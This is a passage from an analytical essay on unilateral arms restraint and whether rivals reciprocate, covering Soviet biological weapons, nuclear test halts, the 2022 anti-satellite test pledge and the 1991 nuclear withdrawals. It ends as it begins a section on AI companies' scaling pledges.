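Pasechnik defected in October 1989, and his firsthand account disproved the common view in London and Washington that a country with nuclear weapons would not bother with biological ones. Nixon's advisers had relied on similar reasoning in 1969 when they judged American biological weapons redundant.

The American and British governments kept the news quiet. President George H. W. Bush did not mention it when he met Gorbachev in December 1989. Hoffman recounts that the British and American ambassadors in Moscow delivered a joint protest on 14 May 1990. According to CISSM, they made clear that they wanted no public discussion. Three days later the American secretary of state, James Baker, gave the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, a paper on the programme during a sightseeing trip. Shevardnadze said he did not think it could be true but would check. In August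 his talking points for a meeting with Baker included the sentence "We have no biological weapons."

Not all the officials who helped with the denials believed them. Ken Alibek, then deputy director of Biopreparat, brought the draft reply to the May protest to Viktor Karpov, a deputy foreign minister. Karpov said he knew none of it was true.

The official position changed after the Soviet Union broke up. Yeltsin had been the Communist Party chief in the Sverdlovsk region in 1979 and believed that the KGB and the military had lied to him about the outbreak. In February 1992 he told Bush that the American accusations were correct and that the deaths had followed an accident at a weapons site. In September a Russian deputy foreign minister said that the country had violated the BWC until March 1992.

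Alibek defected to the United States that autumn and described the genetic research and production plans in far more detail than Pasechnik had. Some of the Americans who questioned him found his account hard to accept, and one army scientist dismissed his description of germs engineered to resist medicines as "sheer fantasy". The CIA and the Defense Department concluded that he had exaggerated how much the Soviet Union could produce, but American teams that visited the plants were astonished by their capacity.

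### Why it took so long

A biological weapons plant has few features that a satellite can detect. At Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, the storage bunkers were recognisable from above, but the other buildings gave no sign of the ten fermenters inside, each four storeys high. Biopreparat also made civilian products, so even a visitor could see legitimate work under way.

Layers of secrecy within the programme meant that most of its staff knew little they could reveal. Only the most trusted scientists could travel abroad, and the KGB watched everyone. Objectors had no free press or independent court to turn to. CISSM's slides suggest that by 1990 only four leaders, including Gorbachev, knew everything. Western agencies therefore had few human sources who could tell them what the buildings were for, and no senior insider defected until Pasechnik.

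The agencies also made poor use of some sources they had. Sergei Popov, a leading Soviet weapons scientist who moved to the United States, said American intelligence officials waited eight years to question him. They then asked mainly whether weapons might spread from four former Soviet sites, and asked little about his own work.

Accusing a treaty partner was also risky. The Carter and Reagan administrations protested about Sverdlovsk six or seven times, and the Soviet foreign ministry answered that they were harming the BWC and destroying détente. The reply was cynical but partly true, because an accusation that Washington could not prove might have weakened a treaty that most countries were keeping. By 1990 the proof was much better, but Western leaders had a different reason to hold back. They needed Gorbachev and did not want to weaken him at home.

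### Discovery without compliance

In the bargaining model, the risk of detection deters cheating only if the cheater loses something when caught, but the Soviet Union and later Russia lost very little.

Gorbachev agreed to let American and British experts visit, starting in January 1991. Smithson writes that the Politburo approved the visits to calm Western suspicions, and that Gorbachev separately ordered weapons work to resume afterwards. Staff removed what evidence they could and memorised cover stories. The visitors still saw chambers for testing explosive dispersal, buildings banked with earth for protection, and safety equipment far beyond what the declared research needed, and they left more suspicious than when they arrived. By 1994 Western teams had visited seven sites, none run by the defence ministry.

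The September 1992 agreement between Russia, Britain and the United States promised access to the military sites too. According to Leitenberg's slides, the Russian military and the officials who ran the arms industry prevented it. Visits were supposed to be reciprocal, so Russian negotiators asked to see American military medical laboratories, including those overseas. They also insisted on agreeing on rules and definitions before any visit to a Russian military site, and blamed the lack of such rules for what they called false accusations after earlier visits. Yeltsin promised to dismiss several of the officials responsible but never did. By 1996 he had told Bill Clinton to stop raising the subject.

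Smithson faults Britain and the United States for applying too little political or economic pressure. Leitenberg thinks they were reluctant to weaken Yeltsin, as they had been with Gorbachev. It is uncertain whether pressure would have worked, because the American ambassador James Goodby doubted that Yeltsin really controlled his own government.

Kazakhstan, by contrast, had inherited the Stepnogorsk plant but had no army command that wanted to keep it. Its government let an American team inside in 1995. The team found that the plant could have made an estimated 300 tons of anthrax in 220 days, and an American programme later paid to demolish it.

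### The failed protocol

The members of the BWC had meanwhile begun discussing adding inspections to the treaty. Experts studied possible methods from 1991 to 1994. After a special conference in September 1994, diplomats negotiated a protocol, a legally binding addition to the treaty, from 1995 to 2001. In March 2001 the chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, offered a compromise text under which countries would declare relevant sites, accept visits to them and allow investigations of suspected violations.

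Drug companies feared that inspectors would learn their trade secrets. According to FAS (2016), states could take any measures they thought necessary to protect confidential information, as long as they made every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' questions another way. The biologist Barbara Hatch Rosenberg told Congress that the text protected such information better than the Chemical Weapons Convention, which the United States had already joined.

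In 2001 the United States rejected the draft protocol and withdrew support for the whole process. Some American critics thought the protocol too weak to catch a determined cheater, while others objected to its effects on industry. The first group had a point, since even supporters said it was not a verification protocol and should not be judged as one. Sims quotes Rosenberg's reply that the protocol's weaknesses were "largely there in compliance with past US demands".

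### Where matters stand in 2026

Diplomats have returned to the question, but they have no draft to negotiate from. A working group on strengthening the treaty has to report to a review conference in 2027 on seven subjects, including compliance and verification. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reports that the group had five negotiating days left after its August 2026 session. The final session opened on 7 December with a message from UN Secretary-General António Guterres, who noted that the treaty still provides no way to verify compliance, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026). Dando and Whitby (2025), who supported the negotiations of the 1990s from outside government, think rapid progress is unlikely.

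The United States says that Russia still has an offensive programme. It made this charge in a State Department finding in April 2021 (quoted in NDU Press, 2023) and again in 2023 (quoted by NTI). Smithson reports that the 2025 assessment described Russia as "extensively modernizing" old weapons sites, including the military virus institute at Sergiev Posad. Outsiders have never entered the main military sites, so they cannot check the charge. Leitenberg and Zilinskas acknowledged in 2012 that the situation inside might be better than people feared.

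Russia also makes accusations. In 2022 it became the only country to have brought a complaint under Article VI, according to the encyclopedia entry *Biological Weapons Convention*. Xinhua's *Russia says declassified U.S. documents support claims over Ukrainian biolabs* (2026) reported that in June 2026 Russia's defence ministry called declassified American documents further evidence of Ukrainian violations. The ministry pointed to a map of laboratories that had studied plague, anthrax and other diseases, but public health laboratories study these diseases too. The Russian International Affairs Council's *Biology is Changing, and the BWC is Falling Behind* warns that without verification the treaty is becoming "an arena for political accusations".

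A death in autumn 2026 raised some of the same questions as Sverdlovsk. An employee of a plague research institute in Siberia died, and Russian officials gave conflicting accounts, according to the Atlantic Council's *Five things to know about the death at Russia’s anti-plague laboratory* (2026). Political Wire's *U.S. Escalates Pressure On Russia Over Siberia Lab Death* (2026) relays that the United States told Moscow that withholding details went against its international health obligations. An accident at such an institute need not involve weapons, since it ordinarily studies plague, but the BWC still gives other countries no right to inspect the institute and check.

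### Whether inspections would have worked

Leitenberg concludes from the Soviet case that a state can cheat on an unverified treaty for 18 years. Iraq provides the best evidence that inspectors could have done better than intelligence agencies. Before the 1991 Gulf War, Western agencies suspected that Iraq had biological weapons but did not identify Al Hakam, the factory built to produce them, and the bombing left it untouched. United Nations inspectors then pieced together enough evidence to make Iraq admit in 1995 that it had produced biological agents. In 2002, after several years without inspectors, American intelligence agencies reported with "high confidence" that Iraq had an active programme, but none existed. Inspectors might therefore have exposed Biopreparat and also corrected an error like yellow rain.

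But Iraq had to accept inspections because it had just lost a war, and nobody could have imposed such terms on the Soviet Union in 1971. If Washington had demanded them, Moscow would probably have refused to sign, and there would have been no treaty banning the weapons. Any inspections Moscow did accept would probably have resembled the visits of 1991, with advance notice, prepared hosts and no access to military sites. Even in Iraq, inspectors with the Security Council's authority and photographs from American spy planes needed four years to uncover a programme with about 500 staff.

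Even visits like those would have made the programme harder to run. A host can remove documents and cultures, but it is much harder to explain a chamber built for explosions or a factory far larger than its civilian output requires. So inspections would probably have limited Soviet production more than research, because a laboratory that alters germs for weapons looks much like one that studies them for medicine. The Politburo's response to the prospect of foreign inspectors under a future chemical weapons treaty supports this. In 1986 it planned to destroy the stocks but keep the research.

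## Test halts the main rival did not join: nuclear tests in 1985, anti-satellite tests in 2022

The Soviet Union could hide its biological weapons programme because laboratory work is hard to observe from outside. Weapons tests are much easier to detect. Seismometers can pick up a large nuclear explosion from other continents, and radar can track the debris when a missile hits a satellite. Yet when the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1985, and when the United States promised in 2022 not to destroy satellites in tests, their main rivals did not join them. Hidden cheating therefore cannot be the only obstacle to rivals matching each other's restraint.

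### The halt of 1958 and how it ended

The nuclear powers had already tried an informal halt. In March 1958 the Soviet Union finished a large series of tests, announced a halt and invited the others to follow. The United States and Britain continued their planned tests, and the Soviet Union resumed that autumn. From November 1958 all three paused testing, without a treaty or inspections, while they negotiated a test ban. On 1 September 1961 the Soviet Union began a new series of more than 50 tests in about two months, including the largest explosion ever set off.

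A series on that scale takes months to prepare, so Soviet engineers must have started while their diplomats were still talking. Moscow had a partial defence, because President Dwight Eisenhower had declared at the end of 1959 that the United States was free to resume, and France, an American ally, had tested its first bomb in 1960. But American officials remembered the episode as a trick. Jack Matlock, who advised Ronald Reagan on the Soviet Union, recalled in a memoir quoted by Bidgood and Revill that many of his colleagues were determined "never to be taken in again".

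### Gorbachev's nineteen months

Gorbachev took power in March 1985 and wanted to get stalled arms talks moving. By April his government was publicly offering to stop nuclear tests on 6 August, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Ready for Moratorium on Atomic Tests*. On 10 June he wrote privately to Reagan to propose a joint halt. On 28 July he wrote again, saying the Soviet Union would stop alone from 6 August until 1 January 1986, and for longer if the United States also stopped testing. He announced this publicly the next day.

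The United States kept testing, but Gorbachev renewed the halt in January 1986 as part of a plan to eliminate all nuclear weapons by 2000. He renewed it three more times, in May after the Chernobyl accident, in August, and in January 1987. The Soviet Union went 19 months without a test, while the United States carried out more than 20. The Soviet Union resumed testing within weeks of another American test in February 1987.

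### Why Washington kept testing

Reagan told reporters in August 1985 that the Soviets had "finished their tests", so a joint halt would stop the United States from catching up. Some of his officials believed the Soviet Union had set off an unusually large number of explosions just before it stopped. NZPA-Reuter's *Reagan not ready yet* reported that he was willing to join a permanent ban, but only after the United States could match Moscow militarily. In April he had rejected a Soviet freeze on medium-range missiles for a similar reason, saying it would lock in an imbalance.

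The two countries were at different stages of nuclear modernisation. Since 1981 Reagan had revived the B-1 bomber and planned to deploy the MX missile and new submarine-launched nuclear cruise missiles. Soviet modernisation had begun in the late 1970s and slowed by 1985. A joint halt would therefore probably have delayed American weapons more than Soviet ones.

American officials also suspected that Gorbachev wanted to use the halt to hold back the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's planned shield against missiles. A Soviet paper prepared for the 1986 Reykjavik summit gives this suspicion some support, because it described how limits on nuclear tests could restrict American work on directed-energy and space-based weapons. The halt could still have been sincere, but part of its appeal to Moscow was that a matching American halt would weaken the United States.

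The way Gorbachev announced the halt made it look like propaganda. Matlock later explained that when Soviet leaders expected no agreement, they typically went public at the same time as they wrote privately. Washington responded in a similar way, hurrying out an invitation for Soviet experts to measure an American test in Nevada so that it could present the offer as a counter to Gorbachev's. The Soviet news agency dismissed the invitation as a distraction. But the way Gorbachev announced the halt explains little of the American refusal, because Washington had known of the idea since April and had held his private proposal for seven weeks.

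Distrust of unverified halts also mattered less than the memory of 1961 suggests. In December 1985 Reagan concluded that the United States would have to keep testing for as long as its security depended on nuclear weapons. That reasoning would have ruled out even a perfectly verified halt. In July 1986 the Soviet Academy of Sciences let American scientists install seismometers near the main Soviet test site as a demonstration of verification, but American testing continued. The Reagan administration valued its own tests more than a mutual halt, so better evidence of Soviet restraint was unlikely to change its mind.

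### What the United States gained by testing on

During the Soviet halt, the United States tested about as often as it had earlier in the decade, mostly for programmes already under way. It would almost certainly have done the same if Gorbachev had not halted Soviet tests, which suggests that it was indifferent to the halt rather than exploiting it.

The United States could still have benefited if its designers made progress while Soviet designers stood still. How much it gained depends on what the Soviet Union would otherwise have tested. Reagan said Moscow had nothing left to test, which made the halt look insincere. If he was right, the halt also gave the United States no advantage to exploit. If he was wrong, the Soviet Union made a real sacrifice and the United States gained up to 19 months of one-sided testing.

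The quick return to testing in 1987 suggests that by then the Soviet Union did have something to test. Even so, any American exploitation of the pause was probably slight, since both countries already had thousands of warheads of proven design, and Bidgood and Revill mention no military advantage that the United States gained from it.

### Whether the halt led to the later agreements

Testing experts from the two countries met six times in Geneva between July 1986 and July 1987. In September 1987 the governments agreed to open full negotiations. The two sides visited each other's test sites in January 1988, and later that year each measured an explosion at the other's site in the Joint Verification Experiment. This work allowed them to ratify two treaties from the 1970s, the Threshold Test Ban Treaty and the Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty, which limit the size of underground explosions.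 Both came into force in December 1990.

Bidgood and Revill think the halt helped revive the subject and so laid the groundwork for these results. The main evidence is that the results came after the halt, but the halt may not have been the main cause. The site visits and the experiment took place after it had ended, and they followed the American plan to measure and limit tests rather than the Soviet plan to stop them.

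That plan was older than the halt. In a speech at the United Nations in September 1984, Reagan had proposed exchanging visits to test sites. Ten days before Gorbachev's second letter, Matlock (1985) noted in a memorandum, *Draft Presidential Letter to Gorbachev*, that the State Department already had orders to prepare the invitation to Soviet experts. In the annex to Bidgood and Revill's study, Tong Zhao gives the American offer much of the credit for the treaties' ratification. Improving relations under Gorbachev might also have produced the same talks even if he had never stopped testing.

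It is more plausible that the halt reduced mistrust. Alan Collins, a scholar of international relations, argued that Soviet persistence despite American refusals began to weaken Western suspicion, much as Osgood's theory of small, repeated steps predicts. Joshua Goldstein and John Freeman found that the halt improved the Soviet Union's image with the American public, American allies and a few of Reagan's officials. That may have made talks easier to start, but it fell well short of the reciprocity Osgood expected. The United States did not stop testing until 1992, after the Soviet Union had dissolved.

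### The anti-satellite pledge of 2022

The United States destroyed a satellite with an air-launched missile in 1985. Congress then barred further tests against objects in space for as long as Moscow conducted no such tests, while Gorbachev's halt to nuclear testing was under way. The following year, Reagan threatened to veto a bill that kept the ban, according to the Lowy Institute's *Golden Dome*.

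On 18 April 2022 the United States became the first country to promise not to conduct destructive tests of direct-ascent anti-satellite missiles, which fly up from Earth and hit a passing satellite. A Russian test the previous November had prompted the decision. That test created more than 1,800 pieces of trackable debris, according to the Secure World Foundation's *Continuing the Destructive DA-ASAT Missile Test Moratorium*, and seven people aboard the International Space Station had to shelter in their capsules.

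In Schelling's terms, the pledge drew an unusually clear line. A missile either destroys something in orbit or it does not, and other countries can track the debris and identify who launched the missile. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Commits to ASAT Ban* (2022) reports that the State Department called the commitment "verifiable and attributable by many parties". But the pledge is narrow, since it lets the United States keep developing these missiles and even use them in a war.

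Canada joined in May 2022, New Zealand in July, Germany and Japan in September, and Britain and South Korea in October, according to the Arms Control Association's *Seven Countries Join ASAT Test Ban* (2022). By January 2025, 37 other countries had made the same promise, including every member of the European Union, but none of them had ever destroyed a satellite in a test. Although some, such as Japan, gave up an option they might one day have wanted, most would not have tested anyway, so few of these pledges count as reciprocity.

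On 7 December 2022, the United Nations General Assembly voted on an American resolution calling on all states to make the commitment. The countries that had carried out such tests did not all vote the same way.

| Country | Latest known destructive test | Vote on the resolution | Made the pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2008 | For | Yes |
| China | 2007 | Against | No |
| India | 2019 | Abstained | No |
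| Russia | 2021 | Against | No |

The resolution passed by 155 votes to 9, with 9 abstentions. After an earlier committee vote, Breaking Defense reported that the resolution had strong support from developing countries that are often sceptical of American proposals.

### Why Russia and China refused

Russia and China want a treaty that bans placing weapons in orbit. On the day of the committee vote, a Russian delegate criticised a related British proposal on responsible behaviour in space. He said it diverted attention from preventing an arms race to secondary subjects, and that its rules would favour Western states. The United Nations' *First Committee 28th meeting* (2022), which records that debate, also shows that Sri Lanka abstained on the American text because it covered only tests and left out research, production and use.

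The way the United States presented the pledge also invited suspicion. FAS's *Debris-Creating Anti-Satellite Tests Score Low on Strategic and Military Benefits* points out that it mentioned Chinese and Russian tests but not its own or India's. Zhao cites the Russian and Chinese refusals as an example of how a proposal can meet more opposition because it comes from Washington.

The United States treats Russian proposals similarly. Russia has promised not to be the first to place weapons in space, and since 2014 it has asked the United Nations every year to endorse that promise. In 2022 the UN committee endorsed it by 123 votes to 50, with the United States and its allies voting against. According to the Lowy Institute article, each side offers binding rules only where it would give up little that it values.

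Neither rival appears to have exploited the pledge. FAS, writing in August 2026, describes no destructive test after Russia's in 2021. Both rivals may be matching the pledge without having promised to, but such tests are too rare for the gap to prove much. Countries other than the United States destroyed satellites three times in the fifteen years before the pledge. At that rate, a gap of more than four years would occur by chance about 40 percent of the time.

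### The position in 2026

The American pledge is still only a policy, which any president can drop. Two resolutions in Congress supporting the United Nations vote lapsed. In July 2026 the American delegate to a United Nations working group listed seven proposals for responsible behaviour in space, none of which mentioned the pledge.

Much of the rivalry now concerns weapons that the pledge does not cover. In January 2025 President Donald Trump ordered work on a missile defence system, later named Golden Dome, that would include interceptors in orbit. China and Russia jointly condemned it (Raju, 2026, *Space security governance*). In September 2026 the American air force secretary, Troy Meink, said that the United States already had weapons in orbit. In December CBS News reported that the Pentagon had confirmed a Chinese space weapon test (*Pentagon confirms China tested a space weapon*).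 The Secure World Foundation's *2026 Global Counterspace Capabilities Report* notes reports that China may have a new missile for destroying satellites from the ground.

### When the first mover has already finished

Reagan had complained that the Soviet Union stopped testing because it had nothing left to test, and the American pledge is open to the same objection. FAS argues that the United States almost certainly would not have made the pledge unless it was confident it could disrupt its enemies' satellites in a war. Satellites follow predictable paths, which makes them easier to hit than incoming warheads, and the United States can practise with its missile defence interceptors. The Defense Department supported the pledge because debris endangers the satellites that American forces rely on. A government that wanted only to protect its own advantage would have made the same promise, so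 the pledge is weak evidence of American intentions.

A halt in which the first mover gives up little may still be worth joining if the rival has also finished testing. Russia and China had both shown by 2022 that they could destroy a satellite, so they would have lost little capability by joining. They probably refused partly so that they could trade a test halt for limits on weapons in orbit. The first mover's small sacrifice is a more persuasive objection when the rival is still behind, as Reagan believed the United States was in 1985.

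A country that has just completed a series of nuclear tests can easily stop for five months, but its scientists keep producing new designs to test. Each time Gorbachev renewed the halt, he was probably giving up more than he had in August 1985, so the later renewals were better evidence of sincerity than the first announcement.

A first mover could wait to show restraint until both sides have finished modernising. The United States and the Soviet Union had done so by 1991, when Moscow matched American nuclear withdrawals within days. But by then both sides may have built the weapons that earlier restraint could have prevented.

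## The nuclear withdrawals of 1991, matched within days

On 27 September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced on television that the United States would give up most kinds of tactical nuclear weapon. These are short-range weapons for use on or near a battlefield, such as artillery shells and depth charges, unlike strategic weapons, which can reach the other superpower's homeland. Soviet President Mikhail Gorbachev responded on television eight days later. Historians call this exchange and a second one in January 1992 the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives.

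Bush said he would act whether or not Moscow reciprocated, but he also listed the steps he hoped it would take. Susan Koch, a former American official, notes in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives 1991-1992* that only his proposals for talks and a new treaty depended on a Soviet answer.

### What each side promised

| Subject | Bush's own step | Bush's request to Moscow | Gorbachev's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
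| Artillery shells and short-range missiles on land | Eliminate all | Destroy all | Matched |
| Nuclear mines and air defence missiles | No separate step | Destroy all, as ground-launched weapons | Partly matched: eliminate the mines, store the air defence warheads and destroy some |
| Tactical weapons of the navy | Take off ships, attack submarines and land-based aircraft; destroy many, store the rest | The same | Matched, with "some" destroyed |
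| Strategic bombers | Take off alert | None | Matched, with their weapons put in storage |
| Intercontinental missiles due for scrapping | Take off alert | The same | Matched: 503 missiles |
| Mobile intercontinental missiles | Cancel two programmes | Keep them at their bases | Partly matched: cancel one programme and keep rail missiles, but not road missiles, at their bases |
| New missiles with several warheads | No separate step | Stop developing them | Left out, except for a halt to modernising rail missiles |
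| New short-range missile for bombers | Cancel | None | Matched |
| Strategic cuts beyond the new START treaty; nuclear tests | No step | None | Exceeded: cut further, and stop testing for a year |

History News Network's *Unilateral U.S. nuclear pullback in 1991 matched by rapid Soviet cuts* (2016) describes the Soviet steps as matching the American ones and sometimes exceeding them. That is fair for most of the steps, but Gorbachev did not take up the request that mattered most to American planners, which concerned missiles with several warheads. Bush's promises also left out the bombs that American fighter aircraft would carry from bases in Europe. Gorbachev proposed that both sides move such weapons from combat units into central storage. The United States withdrew many of its bombs from Europe but kept some there.

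Bush announced more cuts on 28 January 1992, this time mainly to strategic forces, and Boris Yeltsin replied for Russia the next day. Yeltsin repeated Gorbachev's promises and added numbers. Russia would destroy a third of its sea-based tactical weapons, half of its air defence warheads and half of its tactical weapons for aircraft. It would store the other half of the aircraft weapons if the United States did the same.

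The United States took a year to match one Soviet step, a halt to nuclear testing that Gorbachev began and Yeltsin extended. The halt prompted members of both parties in Congress to propose an American one, which Bush signed into law in October 1992. The United States had refused to join Gorbachev's earlier testing halt in the 1980s.

### How many weapons went

By 1991 the United States had nearly 5,000 tactical nuclear weapons overseas, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives (PNIs) on Tactical Nuclear Weapons at a Glance*. The United States completed its withdrawals in 1992 and finished destroying weapons in 2003. About 2,000 of the weapons it destroyed were artillery shells and short-range missiles. By the mid-1990s it had fewer than 1,000 tactical nuclear weapons in total.

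Nobody outside Russia has a comparable count for the Soviet side. Estimates of the Soviet tactical arsenal in 1991 range from 12,000 to nearly 21,700 weapons, so it is hard to tell from a promise to destroy half of some category how many warheads would be destroyed or would remain.

The return of weapons from the other Soviet republics is better documented. On 21 December 1991, four days before the Soviet Union dissolved, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine promised to send all the tactical weapons on their territory to Russia by the following July, and all three did. The National Security Archive (2016), a Washington group that publishes declassified documents, argues that without the Bush–Gorbachev exchange, hundreds or thousands of warheads would have been in the republics when the union collapsed. The December promise suggests that many were still there. The exchange probably started the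 removal, but completing it required the consent of the three new governments.

### Why both governments wanted the cuts

In August 1991 a group of Soviet officials held Gorbachev in Crimea and tried to seize power. The coup failed within three days, but according to the scholar Mikhail Tsypkin, the civilian leadership lost control of the nuclear arsenal during that time. Bush said afterwards that he had not thought an attack on the United States more likely, but that the two countries could do more to keep Soviet weapons safe. Small warheads scattered among army units in republics that wanted independence endangered Moscow at least as much as Washington. In the bargaining model, this danger is the harm that a capability can do to its owner.

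Most of the American armed services were also glad to lose the weapons. Bidgood and Revill report that the navy was already interested in taking nuclear cruise missiles off its surface ships. Bush's national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, called a planned nuclear missile for aircraft in Europe "a terrible program". The United States had dropped its plans for new nuclear artillery shells and short-range missiles before Bush began work on the initiative. Its precise conventional weapons had also proved very effective in the Gulf War that year. The main doubter was the defence secretary, Dick Cheney, whose staff thought that nuclear weapons based abroad reassured allies. But some of those allies wanted the weapons gone, and Bush had plainly made up his mind.

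Both governments also had financial reasons to make cuts. The American budget deficit had reached $200 billion, and Bush asked his advisers whether he could cut anything military to save money and show that the world had changed. The Soviet economy was in a far deeper crisis, and Gorbachev had announced in 1989 that he would reduce weapons production by almost a fifth.

The two governments had finished destroying their intermediate-range missiles in May and had signed START, which limited their strategic weapons, on 31 July. These agreements gave them practice in working together and made it less dangerous to misjudge each other. A country that destroyed its nuclear artillery while the other cheated would still have thousands of strategic warheads to retaliate with, so neither side needed much trust to go ahead.

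### Doubts in Moscow

On the morning of 27 September, an American diplomat, James Collins, briefed Gorbachev on the plan. Bush telephoned Gorbachev later that day, before the broadcast, and also called Yeltsin. Gorbachev did the same on 5 October, calling Bush an hour before giving his own televised address.

Bidgood and Revill suggest that this personal contact may have helped, but it can't explain much by itself. Gorbachev gave Reagan more private warning of his test halt in 1985 than the few hours Bush gave Moscow, and Reagan still didn't match it. It probably mattered more that Gorbachev, unlike Reagan, already wanted what the other side was proposing.

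Many of Gorbachev's senior officials did not believe the offer. Anatoly Chernyaev, his foreign policy adviser, wrote that they had to be persuaded to respond positively. Gorbachev gave the work of responding to a group of generals and diplomats that included the defence minister, Yevgeny Shaposhnikov, according to the diary that the National Security Archive has published. One of the diplomats was a Karpov from the foreign ministry, apparently the same man who had privately admitted that the Soviet Union was falsely denying its biological weapons programme, which was still running.

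Gorbachev's group may have won over some sceptics by not cutting what they most wanted to keep. It considered giving up nuclear bombers altogether but dropped the idea after Shaposhnikov, a former air force officer, objected.

The prospect of savings may have persuaded others. Vitaly Katayev, an official responsible for the defence industry, estimated that the Soviet measures would save about 11 billion roubles, or $263 million at the time. His memorandum is dated 16 October, eleven days after Gorbachev's speech, so this estimate could only have helped maintain officials' support.

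### How much each side would have cut anyway

Bush decided on the American cuts without expecting a Soviet answer, so they would have gone ahead without one. It is harder to judge whether the Soviet cuts would have happened without the American ones. A paper that Gorbachev handed to Bush on 29 October, which accompanies Chernyaev's *Excerpt from the Anatoly S Chernyaev Diary November 2 1991*, reports that the Soviet Union had retired six missile submarines. But Gorbachev had described only three of these as new cuts in his speech, so the other three had evidently been retired already.

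The cancelled programmes are ambiguous too. Bidgood and Revill find no sign that the Soviet Union was developing any new strategic missiles by 1991, yet Gorbachev promised to stop work on a small mobile one. Either some work was still going on, or he was cancelling a programme that was already close to ending.

Moscow also had strong reason to bring its tactical weapons home from republics that were leaving the Soviet Union, whatever Washington did. Their return improved other countries' safety more than any other result of the exchange, but it is poor evidence of reciprocity.

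Other steps look much more like an answer to Bush. Gorbachev put all Soviet strategic forces under a single command a week after Bush had announced the same reorganisation. He stopped work on a short-range missile for bombers, as Bush had, and took his bombers off alert although Bush had not asked him to. The paper of 29 October also promised to cut the Soviet strategic arsenal to 5,000 warheads instead of the 6,000 START allowed. The Soviet government is unlikely to have chosen all these measures in the same week by coincidence.

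Gorbachev gained politically as well. The National Security Archive describes the American proposals as a political opportunity for him when Yeltsin was taking over power at home and Gorbachev's remaining strength was his standing with foreign leaders. Cuts that might have looked forced by economic collapse could now appear to be part of a bargain between equals.

Bush's announcement probably changed the speed and extent of the Soviet cuts more than their direction. That still counts as matching, since the Soviet Union would otherwise have kept some of these weapons deployed for longer. Who was matching whom is less clear, because according to the National Security Archive, Bush's initiatives took up proposals that Gorbachev had made years before. The United States had rejected them when it still wanted the weapons.

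### Promises without inspections

The two governments could act quickly in 1991 because they did not negotiate definitions, timetables or inspections. They never turned the pledges into a treaty or gave each other the right to check them. Satellites can show whether a missile launcher has left its base, but not how many artillery shells are in a bunker.

Russia has published little about what it did. In 2005 it announced that all its tactical weapons were on its own territory and in central storage. In June of that year the State Department complained that Russia had never reported whether it had destroyed its nuclear artillery shells, mines and air defence warheads. In 2007 a Russian general, Vladimir Verkhovtsev, gave some percentages. The table lists them beside the original promises and an estimate for 2026 from *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026).

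| Russian forces | Promise, 1991–92 | Verkhovtsev, 2007 | Estimated warheads, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground | Eliminate artillery shells, mines and tactical missile warheads | Russia committed itself to removing them all | 232, for short- and intermediate-range missiles |
| Air and missile defence | Destroy half of the air defence warheads | Cut by 60 percent | 307, including coastal defence |
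| Air force | Destroy half | Cut by 50 percent | 488 |
| Navy | Destroy a third | Cut by 30 percent on nuclear submarines | 767 |

If Verkhovtsev was right, Russia did roughly what it had promised for aircraft, somewhat more for air defence and slightly less at sea. But he gave no starting numbers, and outsiders could not have checked them if he had. For the ground forces, he mentioned only a commitment to remove the weapons, whereas Gorbachev had promised to eliminate them. The State Department had dropped its complaint from its compliance report by 2017, although Russia had not published the missing information.

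### Russian tactical weapons in 2026

Kristensen and colleagues estimate that Russia has about 1,794 tactical warheads in total, but stress that they have low confidence in the figure. If it is about right, the arsenal has shrunk by 85 to 92 percent since 1991. Some of the decline must reflect the Soviet collapse and the ageing of old warheads, but a decline that large would be hard to explain if Russia had simply ignored its promises.

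Russia has not rebuilt the arsenal either. In 2020 the American military predicted a large increase over the following decade. In March 2026 it put the total at "up to 2,000", as it had in 2018, and the State Department saw no sign of a large-scale increase. Kristensen's group estimated 1,477 the previous year, but most of the difference comes from a change in how the group interprets American statements.

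The clearest conflict with the 1991 promises concerns land-based missiles. Gorbachev said he would eliminate the warheads for tactical missiles. But Russia's Iskander missile, with a range of 350 kilometres, can carry a nuclear warhead, and the State Department lists warheads for ground-launched missiles among Russia's current weapons. Russia may have kept old warheads despite the promise, or destroyed them as promised and later made new ones. Without inspections, other countries cannot tell which happened.

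Russia has also begun to return nuclear weapons to its neighbours. Belarus's president, Alexander Lukashenko, said in April 2024 that Russia had placed "several dozen" there, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russia's Nuclear Weapons* (2026). Kristensen and colleagues found that a storage site in Belarus was still nearing completion in 2026, so it is unclear how many warheads are there. In December 2024 Putin spoke of keeping tactical forces on "constant alert", but Kristensen and colleagues have seen no indication that Russia normally keeps warheads on the launchers.

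According to the Congressional Research Service's *Nonstrategic Nuclear Weapons*, the United States decided in 2010 to retire its last nuclear cruise missiles for attack submarines without asking Russia for anything in return, but a new administration called for a replacement in 2018. Putting such a missile on submarines in peacetime would undo part of Bush's pledge. The same study puts the American tactical arsenal at about 230 weapons, 100 of them in Europe.

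Attempts to replace the pledges with firmer commitments have all failed. The United States and Russia agreed in 1997 to explore limits on tactical weapons, but nothing followed, and their 2002 treaty did not cover these weapons. In 2005 Russia refused further talks until the United States removed its bombs from Europe, which Bush had excluded from his pledge. American and Russian officials discussed possible limits again in 2020, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control*, but they have not met on arms control since January 2022.

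Russia now describes its tactical nuclear weapons as a counterweight to NATO's stronger conventional forces. The American position in 1991 was almost the reverse, since better conventional weapons made tactical nuclear ones easier to give up. The matching cuts held best for weapons that neither side needed and weakened where Russia came to need them again. Russia would probably have kept many of these weapons even if the United States had kept more of its own, so its conduct since then looks more like indifference to American restraint than exploitation of it. A treaty signed in 1992, while both governments still wanted the cuts, would have made the later reversals easier to see and more embarrassing. But Russia suspended inspections under the last strategic arms treaty in 2023, which suggests that a 1992 treaty might not have prevented the reversals.

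## AI companies that promise to slow down, and what their competitors do

In September 2023, Anthropic promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause training of more powerful models or delay a release "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply" with the policy's safety rules. The rules depend on a model's AI Safety Level, a scale loosely modeled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Models at higher levels need stronger protection against theft and misuse.

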